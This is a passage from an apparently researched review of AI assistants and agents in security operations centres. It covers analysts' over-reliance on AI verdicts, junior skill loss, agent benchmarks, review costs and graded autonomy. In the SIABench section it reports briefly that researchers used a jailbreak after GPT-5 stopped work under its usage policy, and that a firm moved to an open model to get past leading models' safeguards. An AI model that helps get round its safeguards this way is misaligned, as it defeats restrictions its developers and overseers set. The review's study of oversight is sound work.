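Intrusion recall improved the most, and this gain is more interesting because people working with the model caught a larger share of intrusions than either did alone. But the difference between 24 of 41 intrusions caught by people alone and 18 of 24 caught with the model could easily be due to chance. Everyone also did the intrusion task alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

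Across both tasks, participants corrected a wrong answer to match the model 28 times and gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one eight times. The model helped more often than it hurt, mainly because it was right much more often than it was wrong. In the intrusion task, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer in about six of 48 sessions, and participants abandoned a correct judgment in five cases. The paper does not match these counts case by case, but they suggest that participants caught few of the model's errors. One non-expert in the phishing task said the AI had changed their mind "easily".

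To test whether people learned anything, Tariq and colleagues had some participants in the phishing task use the model first and then work alone. They kept improving after losing access to it, and the researchers suggest that such models could support long-term skill development.

The evidence for this is weak. The unaided test consisted of three emails in the same half-hour session, so it could not show whether anyone remembered the lesson a week later. No group judged all six emails without the model, so practice could explain the improvement. People using the model also did better at every point in the sequence than people working without it, so whatever participants had learned did not fully replace the assistant.

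### How routine alerts teach people what is normal

Juniors usually learn by repetition. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) describes how a new analyst works through the same phishing lure dozens of times and eventually learns what normal looks like, and so can notice what isn't normal. A junior who handles 20 alerts a day sees about 2,400 in six months. If an assistant closes 80% of them, the junior sees about 480, and most of these will be unusual cases that the assistant could not settle. The junior therefore gets much less practice and a distorted picture of ordinary activity.

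*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that automating triage and log analysis destroys the training ground for future senior experts. Cisco makes a similar point about Tier 1 work. If they are right, the damage may not appear for years, until today's juniors would normally have become senior analysts. D’Hoinne and Shoard, in *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, warn of skill erosion in SOCs, but the figure in their title is a forecast by the consultancy Gartner, not evidence that skills have begun to erode.

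Analysts don't always learn much from routine triage, though. People learn from repetition when they find out whether they were right, and an analyst who closes one of the university's tunnel alerts as benign, for example, may never find out. A junior who reads a good draft from the assistant on each alert, with the evidence attached, might learn faster than one who spends the same shift copying addresses between systems. The risk to juniors' learning is greatest when the assistant closes alerts that they never see.

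### Evidence of skill loss from medicine

Neither the eSentire trial nor the field studies at the university and the multinational company tested how well analysts investigated without an assistant before and after months of using one, so they cannot show whether anyone lost skill.

The nearest good evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

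The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but lost skill is not the only possible explanation. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before they started using it. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed.

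The comparison with SOCs is also loose. A doctor has to notice a shape in a moving image within seconds, whereas an analyst can search a log again. The Polish doctors may have lost a skill they had practised for years, while the main worry in SOCs is that juniors will never acquire the skills they need. The study is a good reason to test analysts for skill loss, but a SOC can't use it to estimate how much to expect.

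### What security workers say about their own skills

In August and September 2026, Swimlane, which sells AI for SOCs, surveyed 500 security workers at US or UK organisations that already used AI. *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 62% said AI was helping them develop their skills and 24% said it was limiting them. These figures reflect the workers' opinions, as the survey did not measure their skills.

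Of those who said AI helped their skills, 92% were more satisfied with their jobs, compared with 91% of those who said it held them back. A manager who looks only at job satisfaction would therefore miss the second group's complaint. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an overall figure of 88%. The 91% in the headline of Swimlane's *As AI Reshapes the SOC Career Ladder, Satisfaction Rises for 91%* matches the figure for those who said AI held them back.

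Swimlane's survey also found that 92% of respondents were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts accepted 46% of the agent's incorrect "benign" verdicts. The trial studied a different group, so it does not prove that Swimlane's respondents are overconfident, but their confidence is weaker evidence of their ability than a test would be.

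Nearly half of respondents (47%) expected AI to make it harder to enter the profession. Most of these expected employers to demand more of beginners. The rest, 10% of the whole sample, expected juniors to have fewer chances to gain experience. Another 41% expected new specialised jobs in overseeing and validating AI. Only 1% thought the career path would stay largely the same.

### Are entry-level jobs disappearing?

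Figures on cybersecurity job postings from 2026 conflict. The consortium led by Cisco found that postings in the G7 countries grew by 9.5% between October 2025 and March 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports an analysis by the recruitment company CyberSN, which found that postings in the United States fell by 26.4% between January and September 2026. The two analyses cover different periods and countries and use different sources of postings.

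CyberSN's researchers do not know whether employers wanted fewer people or whether 2025 was unusually strong. The figures offer some support for the second explanation, because the 2026 total was only about 4% lower than in the same months of 2024.

Neither source shows that AI is eliminating junior jobs. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports from the consortium's data that roles with senior titles grew by 65% and junior roles by 5.9%, so junior roles made up a smaller share of the total. In CyberSN's data, some of the steepest falls were in leadership posts, with postings for chief information security officers down 39%. These falls are hard to reconcile with the simple story that AI replaces beginners and makes senior people more valuable.

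Job postings can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) found that postings for core cybersecurity roles fell by 33% in 2024, when agents that investigate alerts were still uncommon. It was the second yearly decline in a row. Yet the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) puts employment in the sector at 69,600, up from the figure in the previous report. That number covers companies that sell security products and services, so it leaves out many SOCs. A study that followed people into their first SOC job would settle the question, but none of these sources does so.

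There is better evidence that employers now ask for more skills. The share of G7 postings that require AI skills doubled in a year to 28.5%, although CyberSN found almost no change in the share of US postings that mention AI. In a Cisco survey, employers struggled most to find juniors with hands-on experience of AI agents (49%) and technical depth in cybersecurity (48%). Juniors used to build that technical depth by working on routine alerts, so employers who automate those alerts will have to teach it another way.

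Many SOCs may have been bad at developing junior analysts even before AI. In the latest SANS survey of SOCs, 36% of security executives described management's relationship with SOC staff as insufficient or absent. SANS (2026) argues that such a SOC cannot turn junior analysts into senior ones. SANS has an interest in this conclusion because it sells training, and only 69 executives answered. Still, an analyst without a mentor may learn little, with or without an assistant.

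### Assistants as teachers

An assistant can also help people learn. The eSentire analysts who asked GPT-4 to explain a command may have recognised a similar command the next time, although the log does not record whether they did. Removing repetitive work could help too. Muncaster cites a 2025 report by the security vendor Abnormal AI in which 73% of analysts said manual or reactive tasks were stalling their career growth. People who feel stuck on routine alerts may learn more from harder cases, provided they already know what a routine alert looks like.

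*EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom simulation built to teach investigation without giving away the answer. Small groups of students at a Canadian university spent about 90 minutes investigating simulated alerts and deciding which to escalate. They could question five AI characters, each representing a different team, such as the network team or the team that manages user accounts.

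The software had a record of whether each alert was real but instructed the characters not to reveal it. For a suspicious login, the accounts character might report several failed attempts followed by an unusual success, then suggest looking at the login records. The student still had to read the records and decide whether the alert was real, whereas an ordinary assistant would have supplied both the evidence and the conclusion.

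Fifty students answered the same ten multiple-choice questions before and after the exercise, and rated their own ability on a five-point scale.

| Students | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Gain in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management undergraduates (11) | 7.18 | 7.27 | 0.62 |
| Security postgraduates (19) | 6.00 | 7.95 | 0.26 |
| IT and management undergraduates (20) | 6.60 | 6.90 | 0.37 |
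| All (50) | 6.50 | 7.38 | 0.38 |

The 19 postgraduates account for about 84% of the total gain in knowledge. The questions detected little learning among the undergraduates, yet their confidence rose more than the postgraduates' did. Higgins and colleagues suggest that students with less background may need more guidance. In SOCs, too, beginners who feel more capable after working with an AI may not have become more capable.

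The study also had no comparison group, so the students might have improved as much after an ordinary lesson, or because they had seen the questions before. The postgraduates started with the lowest average, which left them the most room to improve. Nobody retested the students weeks later. The software recorded their verdicts and stored the right answers, but the paper reports only the questionnaires, so it doesn't show how well the students investigated. Some found the AI characters useful guides to what to search for, while others got vague or inconsistent answers.

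### Which remedies have been tested?

Analysts can preserve their skills by investigating some alerts without the assistant. This need not take much extra time. If an alert takes 15 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant, doing every tenth alert by hand adds five minutes to 100 minutes of work. A senior colleague should review the result, because otherwise the analyst may practise the same mistakes.

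None of the SOC studies described so far tested this remedy, and the colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that a little practice is enough. After the doctors began using AI, they still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If they lost skill, one ticket in ten may be far too few. But the rate may have fallen because of a heavier workload, in which case the study doesn't show how much practice people need.

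Unaided work also gives no practice in checking drafts. Cisco recommends that students audit and fact-check security output from agents. A SOC could do the same by planting errors in old drafts, as Bono did with the phishing agent's verdicts, and immediately telling analysts which ones they missed. The drill could include far more attacks missed by the assistant than a junior would meet in a year of real alerts. It should also include plenty of correct drafts, because analysts might otherwise become suspicious of everything.

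Other proposals concern the job itself. Cisco wants employers to publish a new route from junior to senior work if Tier 1 triage shrinks. Swimlane recommends making AI oversight a formal responsibility, measuring skill separately from satisfaction, and giving juniors structured chances to practise judgment. These suggestions are sensible, but a survey of opinions cannot show that they work. Zorz reports that 71% of people whose employers had formally redesigned their roles said AI had significantly raised their satisfaction, but the same survey shows that satisfied analysts can still feel they are not learning.

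Simulations have the most evidence so far, but it consists of short-term gains on a questionnaire, mostly among students who already had some background in security. A stronger test would randomly assign new analysts to unaided practice, error drills or ordinary work with the assistant, then give them all unfamiliar alerts six months later with the assistant switched off. It would also have them review drafts with known errors, because the training that best preserves their ability to investigate may not be the best at teaching them to check drafts.

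## Which decisions can be left to the assistant alone?

A SOC can usually leave evidence-gathering and drafting to an assistant, because an analyst can still correct the result before anything depends on it. Letting the assistant close alerts makes sense only if attacks are rare, the assistant misses few of them, or a missed one does little harm. Whether it should act on systems depends mostly on how easily staff can undo the action. For example, they can unlock an account in minutes, but they can't recover a deleted file that nobody backed up.

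### Five steps to delegate separately

A SOC can hand over one step of an investigation and keep the next, as the university did with its read-only agent.

| Step | Cost of an error | Can the SOC undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | A search that stops too soon leaves out the sign of an attack | Yes, while the logs still exist |
| Drafting the report | An invented detail enters the record or reaches a customer | Yes, until someone acts on it |
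| Giving a verdict | An analyst accepts it and looks less closely | Yes, if someone checks in time |
| Closing the alert | An attack continues and nobody investigates | Staff can reopen the ticket, but not reverse the damage done in the meantime |
| Acting on systems | Staff lose access or a service stops | It depends on the action |

Closing a ticket makes the verdict final in practice, because although anyone can reopen it, nobody has a reason to until the attack shows up somewhere else. Gathering evidence can also do permanent harm. For example, an agent that uploads a suspicious document to a public scanning service may disclose a customer's data.

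According to SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026), Prophet Security's guide recommends that AI handle triage and investigation while people govern critical actions. This leaves open whether closing an alert is a critical action. In Bono's phishing trial, most of the productivity gain came from analysts not reading the emails that the agent judged benign, so a SOC that reviews every closure loses most of that gain.

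### How well agents investigate alone

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigating agent from Amazon Web Services, where the researchers work. They replayed 129 patterns from past incidents in real cloud accounts. To replay the theft of an access key, for example, their software might set up accounts and storage, then use the key to move between accounts, list the stored files and copy some out. A language model wrote variations with different names, regions and techniques, and security engineers rejected about 15% of these as unrealistic or short of evidence. The final set had 475 attacks and 319 harmless cases that looked suspicious, such as a deliberately public storage folder.

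The agent identified 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, averaged over ten runs. It missed 14 attacks and called 85 harmless cases malicious. The 73.4% figure may be too high, because the paper's separate results for four types of attack imply a rate of about 69%. The agent did worst on malicious files, where it rejected fewer than half of the false alarms, because it could read the cloud account's activity log but could not see what ran on each machine.

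Begimher and colleagues also counted new findings, which are facts the agent could not have copied from the alert. They report that it found 41.9% of those the engineers expected in the attack cases. But they give the same figure for the best of the four attack types, and the other three were lower, so the overall figure should be lower too. Weighting each type by its number of cases gives about 34%. The agent usually reached the right verdict, then, with well under half of the new evidence that a thorough investigation would find. That may be enough to escalate an alert, but a team that has to remove an intruder needs to know every account the intruder used.

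Attacks made up 60% of the benchmark, far more than in an ordinary queue. If a SOC had 1,000 alerts, 10 of them attacks, and the agent kept the same error rates, it would call about 273 alerts malicious, and fewer than 10 of those would be attacks. It would judge the other 727 benign, with an error rate of about one in 2,500 for such verdicts. The agent would therefore be a good filter but a poor basis for automatic action. The harmless cases may also have been easier to judge than real ones, because the engineers made sure that investigation would reveal clear evidence of benign intent, which the university's tunnel alerts often lacked.

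Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with Tier 2 analysts, who they say detect 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. Their only source for these figures is "SOC operational data", and no analysts worked through the benchmark's cases. It is also unclear how operational data could yield a detection rate, since a SOC doesn't know about attacks that everyone missed. The figures may be reasonable guesses, but they can't show that the agent is better than people.

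In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency tested 11 general-purpose models on a benchmark called SIABench. In the harder part, each model had a Linux machine with investigation tools and answered 229 questions about 25 incidents, such as which address had scanned the network. The researchers took the incidents from training sites for junior analysts and reworded the questions so they didn't reveal what had happened. For example, where the original wording assumed a port scan, they asked whether there was evidence of one.

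The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions about each incident, but it answered every question correctly for only 8 of the 25 incidents. One failure often led to others. For instance, a model that could not extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic could not analyse it either.

Newer models failed less often, but their failures were harder to notice. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of questions and answered 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% and answered 15% wrongly. When an agent gives up, analysts know they need to take over, but they have to discover a wrong answer themselves. GPT-5 also stopped some work because of its usage policy, until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. Such restrictions can also hinder real investigations. SC Media reported in July 2026 that Hugging Face,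 which hosts AI models, used an openly available model to investigate an attack after the safeguards on leading models got in the way.

In the other part of SIABench, four models judged 135 network alerts, made by running detection tools on two public datasets.

| Model | Attacks missed (of 55) | Harmless alerts called malicious (of 80) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 7 | 94% |
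| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 | 69% |

Accuracy is the wrong measure for a SOC that plans to close alerts automatically. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on SIABench, but it missed three attacks and Claude missed one, so such a SOC might prefer Claude. Because that difference could easily be due to chance, the results don't establish which model is safer.

The models tested in SIABench date from 2025 or earlier, and scores were rising quickly. GPT-4o averaged 58% on the incident questions and GPT-5 81%. Current models would probably do better on both benchmarks. On prepared data, the Amazon agent, AIDA and the two best models in SIABench each missed about 2% to 5% of attacks. Whether that is low enough depends on what happens to the alerts they label benign.

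### When to review a "benign" verdict

A "benign" verdict is worth reviewing when

*m* × *s* × *L* > *k*,

where *m* is the chance that the alert is really an attack, *s* is the share of such attacks that a reviewer catches, *L* is the cost of missing one and *k* is the cost of the review.

In the earlier example, an agent with 80% precision and 80% recall screens 1,000 reported emails, about 120 of which are attacks. It judges 880 emails benign, including 24 attacks. Reviewers who catch 54% of those attacks would find about 13. Assuming each email takes 50.5 seconds to review and reviewers cost $60 an hour, checking all 880 would take about 12 hours and cost $741. The review therefore pays for itself if a missed attack costs more than about $57.

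The next table shows how this break-even cost changes with the attack rate and the agent's recall. Precision and the other inputs stay the same.

| Share of emails that are attacks | 80% recall | 95% recall | 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $57 | $223 | $1,106 |
| 1% | $772 | $3,080 | $15,400 |
| 0.1% | $7,790 | $31,100 | $156,000 |

Reviewing everything is clearly worthwhile in the top left of the table, unless missed attacks are almost harmless. In the bottom right, reviewers would probably do more good by spending their time on other work. The figures in the lower rows should be even higher, because people catch a smaller share of attacks when attacks are rare.

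The break-even cost rises from $57 to $120 at the phishing trial's slower pace of just under two minutes per email. It would rise to about $212 if each of the roughly 120 harmless emails that reviewers would wrongly flag caused ten minutes of extra work. Even then, review would pay for itself if more than one in 48,000 missed emails led to a breach costing $10.22 million, the American average that Casoria and colleagues used in their cost model.

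The longer an alert takes to review, the more a missed attack has to cost before the review is worth paying for. With the Amazon agent's error rates and 10 attacks in 1,000 alerts, about one "benign" verdict in 2,500 is wrong. If reviewing each of these verdicts takes ten minutes and catches 54% of the missed attacks, it is worth the expense only when a missed attack costs more than about $46,000. A bank might reasonably pay for those reviews, while a small charity might spend the money on better backups.

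A SOC can review some "benign" verdicts and skip others. Suppose the agent's confidence scores are accurate enough that half of the 24 phishing emails it missed are among the 88 emails with the lowest scores. At 50.5 seconds per review, checking those 88 is worthwhile if a missed attack costs at least about $11, while checking the remaining 792 is worthwhile only if it costs at least about $103. A SOC that can't review every verdict should start with the low-confidence ones and with alerts about its most important systems.

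When a SOC has a backlog, reviewing alerts marked "benign" takes analysts' time away from alerts that nobody has opened. If the unopened alerts contain more attacks, analysts should review those first.

### Should a person approve every action?

The case for letting assistants act alone rests on speed and volume. Security chiefs told Thurner and colleagues that people could not handle the number of alerts without automation. Attackers are also getting faster. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. The attackers' software works faster than people, searches exhaustively, learns at once from its failures and costs little to run.

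The evidence of this pressure is recent. Earlier in November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. The NCSC also said that the attacks it had observed were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Its report is a strong argument for fixing known weaknesses quickly, but weaker evidence that a SOC needs an agent to disconnect machines without asking.

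Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) explains that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while a defender often can't tell whether an action succeeded. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a bad firewall rule can stop the defender's own business. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence. He therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it.

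The NCSC is nevertheless planning autonomous defences. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a system of agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, and Computer Weekly reports that they would not necessarily need human intervention. These positions are compatible if Cyber Shield is a long-term aim, since Chismon describes making such actions safe as an unsolved research problem. For now, Greenberg reports in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, the agency says an organisation should not deploy an agent that it can't understand, monitor or contain.

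Much of the disagreement comes down to which action people have in mind. Waiting for approval gives an attacker more time, while acting at once sometimes disrupts innocent people. If *p* is the chance that the alert is a real attack, *W* the cost of a wrongful action and *D* the extra damage an attacker does during the wait, acting at once is cheaper when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

This calculation assumes that the person approving the action would always decide correctly, so it slightly favours waiting for approval. Suppose an attacker would do $5,000 of damage (*D*) before anyone responded. If wrongly locking an employee's account costs $50 in lost work, an agent should lock it when the chance of an attack is above 1%. If wrongly shutting down a payroll server costs $20,000, the chance must be above 80%. Faster attackers increase *D*, which lowers both thresholds. This part of the argument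 from speed is sound.

Locking accounts automatically also has risks, even though a locked account is easy to restore. With the Amazon agent's error rates and 10 attacks among 1,000 alerts, an agent that locked an account after every "malicious" verdict would lock out about 263 innocent people and stop fewer than 10 attackers. This would still be worthwhile on the assumed costs, because it would avoid $48,000 of damage for about $13,000 of lost work. But the help desk might not cope with 263 calls, and locking a doctor out of a patient's record does more harm than the $50 of lost work assumed for each lockout. An attacker who knew about the policy could also trigger false alarms to lock people out.

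The criteria in the NCSC's framework for judging automation include how many systems an action reaches, its impact, how critical those systems are and how predictable the result is, as well as reversibility. Blocking one outside address for an hour is low-risk by all of these criteria. Changing a firewall rule for the whole company is just as easy to reverse, but it could stop every customer payment until someone notices.

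Over-reliance can also make human approval a weaker safeguard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on the autonomy of security systems, requires approvers to see the evidence and the uncertainty, and to form a view before they see the machine's recommendation. This process would be slow for hundreds of actions a day. A SOC could reserve it for the few actions that would do serious damage if wrong, and let the agent take small, reversible ones without approval.

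### Widening the assistant's authority step by step

Many proposals give an assistant more authority as its track record improves, an approach often called graded autonomy. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels. At Level 0 analysts do everything by hand, and at Level 1 the assistant ranks alerts and recommends steps. At Level 2 it prepares an action and waits for approval, for example before isolating a critical server. At Level 3 it removes phishing emails or isolates infected laptops by itself and refers uncertain cases to an analyst. At Level 4 it handles whole incidents, and people periodically audit its decisions.

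Mohsin and colleagues calculate the level of autonomy, *A*, from a task's complexity *C*, its risk *R* and people's trust in the assistant *T*, each between 0 and 1:

*A* = 1 − (*λ*₁*C* + *λ*₂*R*)(1 − *T*),

where the two *λ* values are weights. The idea is sensible, but the formula gives some strange answers. If both weights are 0.5, a task with the highest possible complexity and risk gets an autonomy score equal to the trust score. With trust of 0.9, the assistant could shut down a power company's control system at Level 4. A task with complexity and risk of 0.1 also scores 0.9, even if nobody trusts the assistant at all.

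Trust in this model is a weighted average of how well the assistant explains itself, its past performance and its certainty. With equal weights, an assistant with a performance score of 0.5 would still get a trust score of 0.83 if it explained itself perfectly and was always certain. Since fluent explanations can make wrong verdicts more convincing, measured accuracy would be a safer basis for trust. Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework in a simulated SOC, which is a reasonable start but can't show how quickly a live SOC should give the assistant more authority.

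*Builder, Defender, Breaker* avoids the first problem by setting a maximum level for each class of action. An agent with a good record could then be allowed to close more kinds of alert, but never to wipe a server without approval if the SOC had ruled that out.

The SOC should also keep a separate record for each type of alert. An agent that handles phishing well may handle cloud logins poorly, and the share of false alarms that the Amazon agent rejected ranged from 48% to 83% across four types of attack. For a new type, the SOC could first hide the agent's verdicts from analysts, then show them, and later let the agent close the alerts it judges benign. If the model changes, or the detection rule changes in a major way, the SOC should return that type to an earlier stage.

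It takes many reviews to show that an assistant rarely mistakes an attack for benign activity. If reviewers check *n* "benign" verdicts and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 3/*n* of such verdicts, provided they would have recognised any attack. Showing that the share is below 1% therefore takes about 300 reviews with no attacks found. At the university, analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. Even if independent experts had confirmed every one, up to about 8% of such verdicts could still be wrong.

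### Auditing the alerts that nobody read

Once the agent closes alerts by itself, a SOC needs to keep checking a random sample of them. Otherwise the SOC has no direct estimate of *m*, the chance that a closed alert is an attack, and can't tell whether automatic closing still makes sense. The sample should be random because analysts who choose what to check will tend to pick alerts that look odd. Reviewers should not see the agent's verdict, because wrong "benign" verdicts made analysts in the phishing trial miss more attacks.

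Sampling works well when misses are fairly common. In the example of 880 emails with 24 hidden attacks, if reviewers checked 100 emails at random and recognised 83% of the attacks among them, as analysts without verdicts did in that trial, they would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. That would be enough to warn the SOC, but the sample would be far too small to measure the agent's recall precisely.

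Random samples are much less useful when attacks are rare. To show that fewer than one closed alert in 2,500 is an attack, reviewers would have to check about 7,500 closed alerts and find no attacks. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,250 hours, which no ordinary SOC can spend on every type of alert.

A SOC can measure recall with less work by planting attacks. Its own testers could carry out 100 harmless simulated attacks and count how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes. If it closes none, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 3%. The testers would have to keep inventing new methods, because an agent that catches older attacks can still miss new ones. When the SOC learns of a real intrusion from someone else, such as a customer or the police, it should also search the closed alerts for signs of the same intruder, since these are the misses its testers failed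 to anticipate.

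## Why do studies of experienced analysts matter, and what would a good one look like?

Organisations count on experienced analysts to catch an assistant's mistakes, but how often they do has not been measured well. The main studies that tested working analysts against known answers were single sessions run by employees of security vendors. The studies that followed analysts through months of real work did not check whether their decisions were right.

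### Who took part in the main studies

| Study | People and experience | Work | What it measured | Funder or researchers' employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSentire chatbot log | 42 analysts with 3 to 5 years, 3 interns | Real, ten months | Queries | eSentire and CSIRO |
| University agent (Banstola and colleagues) | 6 analysts with at least six months | Real, four months | Reuse of drafts, changed verdicts, time | US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research |
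| Multinational company's tools | 18 staff in mixed roles | Real, six months | Field notes and interviews | Universities |
| Interviews (Thurner and colleagues) | 25 practitioners, from under 2 to over 20 years | None | Opinions and reported use | Mostly German universities and institutes |
| Google's incident summaries | 18 analysts, 12 with over ten years | Closed real incidents | Preferences, reported errors, time | Google |
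| Security Copilot trial | 149 novices, 147 professionals | Simulated | Accuracy, time | Microsoft |
| Phishing trial (Bono) | 44 analysts with under 1 year, 65 with 1 to 3, 58 with more | Real emails in a test queue | Accuracy, time | Microsoft |
| Four kinds of explanation | 12 analysts, 12 students | Simulated | Accuracy, time, effort | Palo Alto Networks |

The two Microsoft trials and the comparison of explanations scored decisions against known answers, but none of the three retested participants after months of use. Smaller experiments also scored decisions, but mostly with students, researchers or people with general security knowledge.

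The university study shows that a field study can be careful without measuring accuracy. Two researchers independently coded 78 of the tickets and agreed on 99% of 2,340 yes-or-no codes, but the codes recorded what an analyst did with a draft, not whether the verdict was right.

The table therefore lacks an independent study that measures how accurately experienced analysts judge realistic cases, and how their accuracy changes as they get used to an assistant. Such a study would also help people who build agents compare them with human analysts. Begimher and colleagues had only unsourced figures for Tier 2 analysts to compare with their agent's results.

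Reviewers sometimes mix up results from novices and professionals. A survey table by Ndichu and colleagues lists a time saving on summaries under Microsoft's 149 novices, but the trial found that saving among the professionals.

### Why experience could help or hurt

Experienced analysts know what is normal on their own network, as the university's analysts did with tunnels. They also know which log to open first, so checking a doubtful claim might take them one minute instead of ten. Students in an experiment have neither advantage, and nothing bad happens to them if they guess. Experiments on students may therefore overstate how often working analysts accept a wrong verdict.

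Experiments could also understate how much experienced analysts over-rely on an assistant. An analyst who has read 500 correct drafts has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, whereas most participants in experiments are using the assistant for the first time. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites an earlier review of automation research, which found that people over-relied more often on an aid that was always highly accurate than on one whose accuracy varied.

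Experience in security work is separate from experience with an AI assistant. A veteran in the first week with an assistant knows the network but not how the assistant behaves, while a junior who has never worked without one may have the opposite problem. Researchers who record only "years in security" cannot tell which kind of experience made the difference.

Years in the job may not be a good guide to skill at a particular task. In the phishing trial, the least experienced analysts had higher recall than the others. Bono suggests that junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing emails, which would make recent practice more important than seniority. Newer analysts might also call more emails malicious in general, which would raise both their recall and their false alarms. Bono reports the difference only for recall, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

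### What other fields found

Some evidence suggests that experts doing their own work over-rely on AI less than the people who usually take part in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed research on AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic.

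Three of the studies that found automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, and their evidence for it was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on such tasks. (The review's groups of five, two and three studies add up to ten, not the nine it reports.) Ziadeh and Knoche think a lack of incentive explains much of the difference, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly.

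This explanation is reasonable, but the review compares different studies, not different people doing the same task. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict an uncertain future, which may have made them rely on the AI more. A small study of experts can also easily miss a moderate effect, and only 12 of the 41 papers tested the experts the system was intended for. The phishing trial also counts against the explanation. Its participants were security analysts doing a familiar kind of task for performance-related pay, and the agent's wrong "benign" verdicts still misled many of them.

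*What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. Both groups had ten seconds or less to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After answering, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

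In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time. These rates include trials in which the advice was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores.

The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1%), but this comparison is doubtful. The analysis covers 516 of the cadets' trials, which is roughly the number of easier trials with AI advice of any kind. It therefore seems to count a cadet as rejecting the AI's advice even when the AI had just confirmed the cadet's correct answer and the cadet kept it.

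The cadets had more military training and knew more about AI, and either could have helped them. They also got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers tested the cadets in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets are not yet serving officers, so the study supports the idea that training helps but provides no evidence about long experience. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which is a warning for SOCs with a well-regarded assistant.

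*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for evidence on people with long experience. The researchers tested 28 pathology experts, 15 of whom had worked in the field for more than 15 years. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds per image. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a genetic test.

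In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), an expert switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, on the other side of the threshold. In 29, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong answer. The typical error in the estimates still fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. An assistant can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still cause new errors at the threshold where a decision changes.

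More experienced experts moved less towards the AI's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance was about 0.18 lower among those with over 15 years of experience than among those with under 5. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced people might also ignore good advice, so lower reliance is not necessarily better judgment. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

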